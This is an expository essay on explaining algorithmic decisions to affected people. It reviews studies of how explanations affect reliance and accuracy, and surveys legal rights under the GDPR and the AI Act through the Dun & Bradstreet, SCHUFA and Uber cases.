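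The designer chooses between a local and a global explanation, and between showing how inputs change the output and tracing the model's internal workings. Practical limits narrow the choice. Some methods need access to the model's internals, which an authority may not have if it bought the system from a vendor. LIME can run the model hundreds of times for a single explanation, which can delay a caseworker who is meeting with a claimant.

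Readers need to be comfortable with statistics to understand numerical explanations. Charts and heatmaps are quick to read, but people easily infer more from them than they show. Text is the most accessible format for people affected by an AI system, but a fluent paragraph can leave out uncertainty and make readers think they understand when they do not.

Dhar and colleagues use the example of an imaginary hospital whose model estimates which heart-failure patients will be readmitted within 30 days. The "who" is a clinician with little time and no training in machine learning. The "what" is the set of factors behind one patient's score, which SHAP can supply with little computation, and the "how" is a ranked bar chart. They then criticise their own design. It serves the clinician but leaves out the patient, and if earlier hospital stays partly reflect poverty, the chart will present them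 as neutral medical facts.

The framework makes such choices explicit but leaves them to whoever applies it. As with the ISO procedure, a hospital could follow it carefully and still write no explanations for its patients. A well-chosen format would not be enough for those patients either. Kolářová and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that current explanations describe how a system works, but the people it makes decisions about also need to be able to challenge the outcome.

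### A design workshop with employment consultants

Estonia's Unemployment Insurance Fund has used a prediction tool called OTT since 2020. The tool estimates the chance that a newly unemployed person will find a job within 180 days and lists the factors that raise or lower that chance. Its model is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Employment consultants use the scores to decide how case managers should divide their time, and case managers use them to choose measures for a client, such as a language course.

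Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining It Your Way*, spent a day in Tartu with two of these consultants and three case managers, redesigning OTT's explanations. They combined the ISO design cycle with a procedure by Liao and colleagues, in which designers collect the questions that users would put to a system and derive the requirements from them. The day went as follows:

1. The consultants and the case managers, in separate groups, each invented a typical colleague and mapped her working day, which included meetings with six to eight clients.
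2. They listed the problems she would meet, both with OTT and with the other software on her screen.
3. The researchers gathered the participants' questions and sorted them into three types: why a client got this prediction, what the client could do to improve it, and how OTT works in general.
4. Each group picked one problem, drew a solution on paper, showed it to the other group and revised it.

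The participants thought OTT was usually right and trusted its developers, but they seldom mentioned its predictions to clients. One said she would make a poor impression if she could not give the reasons for a prediction. Both groups chose to work on the problem that staff did not know how to interpret what OTT showed them, and their designs were similar. Clicking on a factor would open a short text explaining, for example, that a client in a rural area without a driving licence can reach few workplaces. Staff wanted a suggestion next to each explanation and a way to copy both into the client's action plan with one click.

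The users did not want charts, because their software already showed them plenty and they could read text faster. That finding by itself made the day worthwhile, since a developer working alone might easily have added another chart.

The suggestions are riskier because the staff's design would turn a statistical association into advice. OTT has learned from past records that people without a licence find work less often in rural areas, but getting a licence would not necessarily help this client find work sooner. People with licences may differ in other ways, such as having more money or experience. The fund would need evidence from clients who had followed such advice to know whether it helps.

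No job-seekers took part. Weitz and colleagues recommend including them in such work because the tool's recommendations affect them substantially. The absence of job-seekers may well have influenced which problem the groups chose. Staff had also complained that information from the employer register was missing, that they could not edit what OTT showed and that they had nowhere to add notes. A job-seeker whose record lacks two years of work would have good reason to put those complaints first.

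Fairness might also have received more attention. The participants had no strong views on it, and one saw no problem because staff decide how to use the tool, though clients have no such control. Weitz and colleagues cite research showing that such systems are more likely to misclassify members of minorities, such as foreigners, as high-risk job-seekers.

The workshop ended with paper prototypes and a discussion, so it produced evidence about what five people wanted but did not test whether the new explanations would improve decisions. People's opinions are a poor guide to that. Earlier experiments by Buçinca and colleagues found that participants' ratings of an explanation did not predict how well they performed with it, and that results from simplified practice tasks did not carry over to real decision tasks.

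### Relying on a system when it is right

Researchers testing an explanation must first define success. Many have measured trust, usually by questionnaire. But a caseworker may distrust a tool and still follow it because she has no time to do otherwise, or she may trust it and follow it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews studies that measure behaviour instead. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A person relies on a system appropriately if she can tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice and acts accordingly.

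Suppose a tool advises two caseworkers on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right in 80 of them. The first caseworker accepts every suggestion, so she gets 80 decisions right and passes on all 20 of the tool's errors. The second accepts 70 of the 80 correct suggestions and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she also gets 80 right. She has corrected the tool's errors for ten people but harmed ten others with errors of her own. A study that reported only accuracy would find no difference between the two caseworkers.

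Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies that met their criteria, which included an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Seven reported that an explanation or other aid improved reliance, five that it made reliance worse and six that it had no clear effect, with some studies counted more than once. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, so the review provides little evidence about experienced caseworkers, who may recognize an odd score.

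### How much explanations add to accuracy

Researchers have studied accuracy far more. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Participants chose between two possible answers, and the researchers recorded how many they got right. Some worked without help, some received an AI's prediction, and others received a prediction with an explanation.

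Because the tasks differed, Haag converted the results to a common scale, the standardised mean difference:

$$g\approx\frac{\text{average score with explanations}-\text{average score in the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of individual scores}}$$

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals' scores vary. To make $g$ easier to picture, we can convert it into the chance that a random person from the group with explanations scores higher than a random person from the other group. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, that chance is

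$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no effect, the chance is 50 percent. The last column of the table applies this formula to Haag's results.

| Comparison | Effect ($g$) | 95% interval | Chance of a higher score with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 64% |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 52.5% |
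| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 51.4% |
| The same, feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 53.1% |
| The same, similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 | 52.0% |
| The same, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 | 49.4% |

People did clearly better with an AI and explanations than on their own, but most of the gain seems to come from the AI's prediction, and the explanation adds very little. If individuals' accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would mean nine more correct decisions in every thousand.

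Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias based on factors such as how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they excluded participants afterwards. The four studies at high risk reported an average gain of 0.28 from explanations. Without those studies, the overall gain drops to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero. The studies at low risk show a gain of 0.05, which is not statistically significant.

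Feature attribution is the only type in the table whose interval excludes zero, but the three intervals overlap widely and Haag's test found no significant difference between the types, so these results don't show that it is the best. The result for counterfactuals also provides little evidence of their value to a refused loan applicant, because participants in these experiments were making the decisions, and a counterfactual is most useful to the person the decision is about.

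An average near zero can hide explanations that help in one setting and do harm in another. Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type. In one medical image task he cites, people performed better, with less effort, when explanations showed why the AI had reached its result than when they had to think through hypothetical changes. In an investment task, explanations led people to weigh some information wrongly, and their decisions sometimes got worse.

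Two earlier experiments found much larger benefits. In *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration*, Senoner and colleagues (2024) tested factory workers inspecting electronic products for defects and radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Some participants saw only the AI's assessment, while others also saw a heatmap of the parts of the image that led to it. The heatmap improved performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and 4.7 points among the radiologists.

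The participants were experts doing real inspection tasks, which makes the result hard to dismiss. They could also check the explanations, because a heatmap shows a factory worker where to look and she can see whether the solder is cracked. A caseworker who reads that a claimant's work history lowered his score has no comparable way to check it. Haag's average is therefore probably a better guide to welfare and credit decisions than the factory result, though few of the experiments behind it resemble a welfare office either.

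### Whether people read the explanations

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, set out to compare explanation formats and found by accident that people may barely look at an explanation. Online participants saw data on Portuguese university students, such as grades and tuition debts, and predicted who would drop out, supposedly so that those students could get extra support. For each of 15 students, they made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some participants got no explanation, and the rest saw how much each feature mattered, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text.

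In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling the reader to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87 percent missed it. Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8 percent of cases.

Spillner and colleagues blame the design of their test as well as the readers. They had hidden the instruction in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. In general, participants spent about 46 percent less time on the AI's advice when it matched their own view. They spent the most time on text explanations, about four times as long as on a suggestion with no explanation.

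The slowest final choices were less accurate than the fastest, perhaps because hard cases take longer. Participants were right in 75.1 percent of the choices they made in under two seconds and 66.8 percent of those that took more than twenty. Overall, their accuracy rose from 65.5 percent before the AI's advice to 72.3 percent after it. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, or 73 percent, so participants would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion.

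This is discouraging for anyone who relies on a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes. If a caseworker already believes that a claimant is cheating and the model's output supports that belief, she will probably skim the explanation. That is when the claimant most needs a careful reader, because nobody else in the office is likely to question the decision. However, the participants were paid online volunteers, and a caseworker who must sign the decision may read more carefully.

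Changing the procedure may help more than changing the format. In an experiment cited by Spillner and colleagues, Buçinca and others tested several ways of making people think before accepting the AI's advice, including asking for their own decision first. These measures reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less. An office that chose its procedure based on staff preference might therefore choose a less effective one.

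### Explanations with and without feedback

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 74 studies, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reached a more pessimistic conclusion than Haag. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when humans were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explanations did not improve the result.

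This is a much harder standard than the one Haag used. In a hypothetical study, people get 70 percent of cases right on their own and the AI gets 80 percent. People reach 76 percent with the AI's advice and 77 percent when explanations are added. Haag would correctly record a small gain from explanations over advice alone, while Vaccaro and colleagues would correctly record a loss for the combination compared with the AI alone.

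Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 studies in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* because they suspected that participants had never had a chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

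The reanalysis used the same standard as Vaccaro and colleagues, so a positive number means that the human and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, the estimate was 0.30 (95 percent interval −0.18 to 0.48). When they had explanations but no feedback, it was −0.31, with an interval entirely below zero (−0.48 to −0.11). Among studies without explanations, there was no evidence that feedback made a difference.

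Berger and colleagues give a plausible account of why explanations and feedback might work together. An explanation draws attention to the features the AI relied on, and feedback shows whether relying on them led to the right answer. After enough cases, a person can learn that the AI does well with one kind of applicant and badly with another. Without feedback, the person sees a sensible-looking reason whether the AI is right or wrong.

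The evidence for this account is still limited. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ten that provided it may have had better results for some other reason, such as easier tasks. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and only three of the ten reported how people's use of the AI changed over time. An experiment that assigned feedback at random would be a much better test.

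Even if feedback works, public authorities will often find it hard to provide. An Estonian case manager waits up to 180 days to learn whether a client found a job, and the help she gave in the meantime may have changed the result. When an office wrongly stops someone's benefit, the caseworker may learn of the mistake only if the claimant appeals.

### Trust in an unfavourable decision

Explanations may also make appeals less likely. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had decided against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation in the case, and a third got no explanation. The researchers' press release of November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives these averages on scales of one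 to seven:

| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the result) |

According to the release, explanations raised trust by making the process seem fairer. Feeling respected was the most important part of this perceived fairness, accounting for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust.

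A court could reasonably call this a success. Losing parties are entitled to know how the court reached its decision, and treating them with respect is worthwhile whether or not they appeal. Appeals are slow and expensive, and the explanations may spare some people an appeal they would have lost. Participants who received explanations still leaned towards appealing, with an average intention above the midpoint of the scale.

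But a litigant should appeal when the decision is wrong, and the reported results do not show whether explanations helped people recognise a wrong decision. The most worrying result is from the group that read only a general description of how the AI worked. Such a description contains almost no evidence about whether the court decided a particular case correctly, yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points. An account of how the AI had reached its recommendation lowered it only slightly more, by 0.93 points. Most of the effect therefore seems not to depend on information about the case.

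Suppose a general explanation persuades a fifth of the people who would have appealed a court's decisions to give up, regardless of the merits of their cases. A fifth of the errors that appeals would have exposed will then stand. The court will see fewer appeals and more satisfied litigants, and may conclude that its system is working better, even though the explanation has pacified people with good cases. An explanation that discouraged only people with weak cases would be a real improvement.

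The experiment does not show which of these would happen in practice. Participants only imagined a case, with none of their own money, home or liberty at stake, and said whether they would appeal. Real litigants also have lawyers, deadlines and fees to consider. Still, a court that adopts explanations because they increase trust has a reason to make them soothing, and it should not measure success by a fall in appeals.

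### Testing whether affected people can find an error

Almost all of these studies measure how accurately users decide or how much people trust a system. Haag's participants were decision-makers, and so were those in the studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis and by Berger and colleagues. The Dublin researchers put participants in the position of someone a decision had gone against, but measured their trust and willingness to appeal. Hardly anyone has tested whether an explanation helps people discover that a decision about them is wrong and get it corrected.

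Such a test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could give participants a refusal and a file of facts that participants know to be true of themselves or have learned beforehand. In some files, the refusal would rest on a planted error, such as a missed payment that never happened. The researchers would randomly assign participants to receive no explanation, a SHAP chart, a counterfactual or a copy of the data the model had used. They would then count how many people found the error and how many challenged a correct decision.

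Both counts matter, for the same reason that over-reliance and under-reliance both matter among caseworkers. An explanation that led everyone to appeal would expose every error but overwhelm the office, and no errors would come to light if the explanation reassured people so much that nobody appealed. The trial would also test Huang and Grote's proposal, since they expect people to find more errors by checking their own data than by reading any explanation of the model.

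Authorities could also test explanations with real decisions. A benefits office could randomly assign claimants to receive different explanation letters, then have independent reviewers re-examine a sample of cases from each group, including cases nobody appealed. Comparing the reviewers' findings with the appeals would show how many wrong decisions the recipients of each letter challenged and how many went unchallenged. The office would also have to record the outcome of each challenge, because spotting a false entry in a file does not help a claimant if no official has to correct it.

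## Legal rights to an explanation and to contest a decision

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires some organisations to explain an automated decision and to reconsider it if the affected person objects. A dispute in Vienna over a mobile phone contract shows how hard this requirement can be to enforce.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

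The customer, known in the court papers as CK, wanted a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The phone company refused because an automated credit check by another company, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, recounts the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025):

1. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision.
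2. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had told her enough. It had said that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company.
3. The company gave her nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, to make it comply. The city refused, on the ground that the company had already met its obligation.
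4. CK challenged the city's refusal in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert and in 2022 asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

By then the Vienna court had seen clear signs that the company's explanation was untrue. The information CK received, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, but the profile behind the refusal listed her as unable to pay €10 a month.

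The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won her case. She still had no explanation, because the Court interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

### When the right applies

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The journalist Luis Rijo explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) that an organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

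Article 15 gives people access to the data an organisation holds about them. For automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, it also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", the phrase CK relied on.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to escape it by having an employee approve every output. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2017 that a token review does not count as human involvement. A credit agency could also argue that it only supplies a score and that the bank makes the decision. The Court of Justice largely rejected that argument in a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. Austria's highest administrative court took the same approach in a June 2026 ruling (gesetzefinden.at,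 2026), which held that a score can have the effect Article 22 requires if it is decisive in another company's decision about a person.

### What counts as an explanation

In CK's case the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must also be concise and easy to follow, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the company from these duties.

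Sending someone a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is therefore not enough, because most people could not use either to challenge a decision. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the Court did not make it compulsory.

A true counterfactual may not mention the entry that is wrong, as in the loan example. EU law partly solves this problem through a separate right, in the opening words of Article 15, which entitles people to the data itself so they can check it for errors. Article 16 lets them have those errors corrected. Huang and Grote advise lenders to show applicants their data, and EU law already requires this when the applicant asks.

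It is much harder for a person to check whether the explanation is true. The expert in Vienna thought that CK needed the data about her, the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With that list, CK could have tested whether the stated rule produced the scores. The Vienna court agreed that no one could verify the company's account without all this information.

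The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list and instead favoured an explanation that an ordinary customer can understand. But a short, plain explanation is also easier to make up. CK could understand "equal weighting", but it apparently did not describe the calculation that had lost her the contract. The Court did say that if the Vienna court confirmed that the score the company had given CK differed from the result of the actual profiling, the company must explain why.

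### Trade secrets

The list of other people's scores would have contained their personal data, and the company regarded its formula as a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a company with such an objection must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. It may order full or partial disclosure, or withhold a particular item entirely, but the person should not be left with no information.

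Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow this, because the competing interests must be balanced case by case and a national parliament cannot fix the result in advance.

This procedure gives the explanation a forum in Bovens's sense. A judge who has the formula and the data can rerun the calculation and compare the result with what the company told the customer. The customer must still trust the judge, but that is far better than trusting the company. The procedure requires a judge or regulator with enough time and technical help, and in CK's case the Vienna court needed an expert even to determine what the company should hand over.

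Some Austrian courts have moved faster since the judgment. Rijo reports that in May 2025 one ordered a credit agency to supply a compliant explanation within four weeks.

### Proving that the score mattered

A refused customer first has to show that the score led to the refusal, and in Germany this had become a serious obstacle. SCHUFA compares a person's data with groups of people who had similar data in the past, and sends the resulting probabilities to banks and shops. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), Beata Hubrig describes how the bank referred customers to SCHUFA, which replied that it had merely supplied a number and the bank had decided. Under the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling, SCHUFA could be responsible, but a customer could hardly prove how the bank had reached its decision.

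Four people who had received letters from SCHUFA in 2023 sued for an explanation of their scores. The lawyer Clemens Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* that one man's letter listed probabilities from 2.13 to 22.43 percent that he would meet his obligations, all for enquiries from the same bank, with no explanation of why they differed. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it weighted its criteria.

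On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's top civil court, set aside the orders against SCHUFA and sent all four cases back to Dresden (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). SCHUFA won its appeals, but the written judgments are much better for consumers than that result suggests (quoted at length in Rijo, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, 2026).

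The judges accepted that when a refusal promptly follows a score, the score is presumed to have caused it. A customer can usually show both events with SCHUFA's list of enquiries and the date on the bank's letter, so she no longer needs the bank's internal papers. The judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof.

If a score did decide the matter, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data, such as past payment defaults or the length of the person's credit history, and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse by making a general claim that the method is secret. The Dresden court must now examine each score separately, and the claimants must reword two parts of their requests that the judges found too vague.

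The judges also questioned whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. The man in Pfitzer's account had a base score of 20.22 percent, but if banks never see that score, they cannot refuse him because of it.

Hubrig objects that people must now suffer a loss before they can find out how the calculation works. She argues that citizens in a democracy should be able to question the systems that govern their lives before those systems exclude them, and that the judges have reduced a right of self-determination to a tool for limiting damage. Someone who expects a bad score may never apply for the flat or the loan, and so never get the refusal that would entitle them to an explanation.

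The judges' limit still makes sense because the Court of Justice said this right is meant to help people contest a decision, and they can't do that before a decision exists. Hubrig wants public control of scoring itself, and letters to individual consumers would be a poor way to achieve that, even if SCHUFA had to send one to everybody.

German law changed again within weeks, when section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, a new provision on scoring, took effect on 20 November 2026. The conference of Germany's data protection authorities explains its scope in *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). The section adds another exception to the ban on solely automated decisions, but companies still need a legal basis under the GDPR to process personal data. The authorities want companies to take account of the section's lists of criteria even when a human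 makes the final decision.

### The fine on Uber

CK and the SCHUFA claimants each had to bring their own case. A regulator can examine a practice that affects many people, as the Dutch data protection authority did with Uber. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out.

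The case began in France, where a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to the French regulator's *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026). The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It found that the deactivations significantly affected the drivers and were solely automated, because no human had taken part in them. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026).

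The decision is dated 17 August 2026, and the fine would be the second-largest under the GDPR, according to Toby Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. CTV News reported in *Netherlands fines Uber 825M euros for suspending driver accounts* that Uber called the fine "disproportionate". Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The European Data Protection Board records that Uber has stopped the violations.

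The authority had fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly. The new fine is more than 80 times as large, and most of the findings behind it concern how Uber made decisions. The fines are not directly comparable, since the new case covers both automated decisions and the information given to drivers, but they suggest that a company risks a larger fine for breaking rules on how it may make decisions than for explaining itself badly.

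A driver wrongly suspended in 2019 gains little from a fine in 2026. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation, but they have to claim it separately. Human review might not have saved the driver's account either. A reviewer with a long queue of suspected fraud cases might skim those where she already agreed with the software, as participants did in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

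Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies once a human reviewer takes a real part in a decision, and the affected person may then lose the right to an explanation under that law. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills some of this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, whether or not a human is involved. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can require clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

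Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act, except those used in critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. The list includes systems for scoring creditworthiness, assessing claims for public benefits and deciding whether to end someone's employment. A benefits claimant whose caseworker consulted a risk score would therefore have a right under Article 86 that she might not have under the GDPR.

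An explanation of the main elements of the decision also has to cover more than the model. A welfare office would have to explain how the caseworker used the score and what else she considered, which is closer to the account of conduct that Bovens's forum needs.

Article 86 is narrower than the GDPR in other ways. It applies only where EU law provides no equivalent right elsewhere, and other laws can restrict it. It gives no right to have the decision reviewed, so the claimant must take the explanation to whatever appeal body already exists. It also places the duty on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. If a phone company buys only a finished score, it may argue that the credit agency is the one using the system, while the agency may reply, as SCHUFA did, that it made no decision.

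A claimant can safely count on the right in Article 86 only from 2 December 2027. The article is in Chapter IX of the Act, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, the kind listed in Annex III, to 2 December 2027. Those rules are in Chapter III, as are the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. If the postponement covers only Chapter III, Article 86 has been in force since August 2026, but until the classification rules apply, an organisation can argue that its system is not yet legally high-risk. The later date of August 2028, for AI built into regulated products, does not affect Article 86.

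### California and the United Kingdom

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, according to Rijo. The rules impose duties on businesses from 1 January 2027. They apply when technology fully or largely replaces human judgement in significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing, jobs and health care.

| | GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act Article 86 | California's rules |
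|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Covers decisions with no meaningful human involvement | Covers decisions with or without it | Covers decisions where technology replaces or largely replaces human judgement |
| What the person can learn | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | How the technology used their data, and the outcome |
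| What the person can do | Obtain human intervention and contest the decision, if it rests on contract or consent | Nothing further under the article itself | Opt out, with exceptions |
| Trade secrets | An authority or court weighs them | The article has no rule of its own | The business may withhold them |

The main difference is that the GDPR forbids solely automated decisions unless an exception applies, whereas California permits them and lets people opt out. A business can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision. For someone in CK's position, that appeal could be more useful than an explanation, provided the reviewer looks at the evidence afresh. But a Californian business can withhold trade secrets without first showing them to a judge, so she would find it harder to discover a false explanation.

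The United Kingdom has moved towards the Californian position. Since February 2026, its law has allowed organisations to make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

### Whether the right is worth having

The Court of Justice defends the right to an explanation mainly because people who do not know why a company refused them cannot sensibly give their side or contest the decision. CK's case supports this strongly, since nobody would have noticed the contradiction between her excellent score and her refusal if she had not asked how the company had reached its result.

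Another argument for a right to an explanation is that someone who loses a livelihood or a benefit is owed reasons as a matter of respect, even if the decision was right and an appeal would fail. The danger, as with the explanations in the Dublin court experiment, is that a well-written letter can make people feel respected without giving them anything they could use to contest the decision.

The right may also change which systems organisations choose. The Court of Justice did not accept complexity as an excuse, so a lender that cannot explain its model is breaking the law. Lenders can comply with almost no effort by using a short points system, which gives them a legal reason to follow Rudin's advice and use interpretable models. However, a lender might instead attach a SHAP chart to a black-box model and rely on nobody testing it.

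Some legal scholars writing in 2026 call technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and the phrase fits what happened in Vienna rather well. The law required an explanation, the company provided a sentence about equal weighting, and the city accepted it as compliance. Post-hoc methods are a further concern because a bank can change the explanation just by choosing a different reference applicant.

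But the objection is weaker where someone checks the explanation. The words "actually applied" make its accuracy a factual question for a court, and the trade secret procedure lets the court see the material it needs to answer that question. Few explanations will ever come before a judge, though, because most people would switch phone companies rather than fight for years, as CK did, over a contract worth €120 a year.

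### Explaining a decision without the evidence

Even an honest organisation may be unable to explain its decision, because the relevant facts are spread among several companies. SCHUFA knows how it weighed a customer's payment history but may not know the bank's cut-off. The bank knows its cut-off and whether it considered the customer's salary, but it receives only the finished score from SCHUFA. A full explanation needs information from both. The 2023 ruling puts a duty to explain on the credit bureau, and Article 86 will put one on the deployer, but each can disclose only the information it has.

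Systems also change while a case is going on. The SCHUFA litigation concerns letters from 2023, and since spring 2026 SCHUFA has been replacing the scoring model that produced them. Running a claimant's data through the new model would show what score he would get today, but not why a bank turned him down three years ago. To explain that refusal, SCHUFA needs a working copy of the old model and the data as it stood on the day.

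A human reviewer leaves even less of a record. If a caseworker overrides one risk score and accepts the next without noting why, the office can only ask her months later, and she may give a reason she thought of afterwards. This gap will matter more once claimants can rely on Article 86, which entitles them to an explanation of the main elements of the decision.

An authority that wants to explain its decisions has to prepare before it makes them. For each case, it should store the data, the model version, the score, the cut-off and the caseworker's reasons, because without these records any later explanation would be a guess. If it buys the system, the contract should require the vendor to keep old versions and rerun them for appeals. The records cost money and contain sensitive data, so the authority should limit who can access them and how long it keeps them.

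### Errors that no single case reveals

Suppose that a delivery platform uses software to suspend couriers for suspected fraud. It wrongly suspends 5 percent of honest couriers who work by day and 10 percent of those who work at night, because night-time journeys are unusual in its training data. Every suspended courier receives a true explanation, such as "three of your journeys took much longer than expected". Each can contest the suspension, and the platform may even reinstate everyone who does.

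A courier could not tell from any of these letters that honest night workers face twice the risk of wrongful suspension that honest day workers do. Comparing notes with friends would probably not help either. Among 20 honest couriers on each shift, we would expect one wrongful suspension by day and two by night, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Among 1,000 on each shift, we would expect 50 and 100, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. Only someone with records from both shifts, including those of couriers who were never suspended, can find the fault.

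Successful appeals might even help to hide a recurring error. The platform corrects one suspension at a time while its software keeps making the same mistake, and couriers who lack the time or language skills to appeal stay suspended. The cases that reach a reviewer are a poor sample of the errors because they come from the people best able to complain.

The Vienna expert asked for a year of other people's scores only to check CK's own score, but that list would also have provided the right kind of evidence. A customer will seldom get such a list because it contains strangers' data, but the GDPR gives data protection authorities access to all the information they need for their work. The Uber drivers got a regulator to investigate in this way by complaining together, with an association organising them. They knew, or at least suspected, that software had locked them out. People who don't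 know that an authority is scoring them have no reason to complain, so a regulator won't learn about the system from them.

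## Public registers, impact assessments and outside audits

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority spent years wrongly accusing tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It often demanded the whole benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a similar mistake. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials could not see why a family had scored highly, and parents did not know that software had helped to single them out. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

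A parent could not have discovered from a single letter that the model treated foreigners differently. Questions in the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021) cite a motion for an algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms that authorities use. The register was meant to let anyone, including outside experts, watch for discrimination. The national register opened in December 2022. Agencies can also publish impact assessments, and journalists, auditors or affected people can test a system without relying on its owner's account of it.

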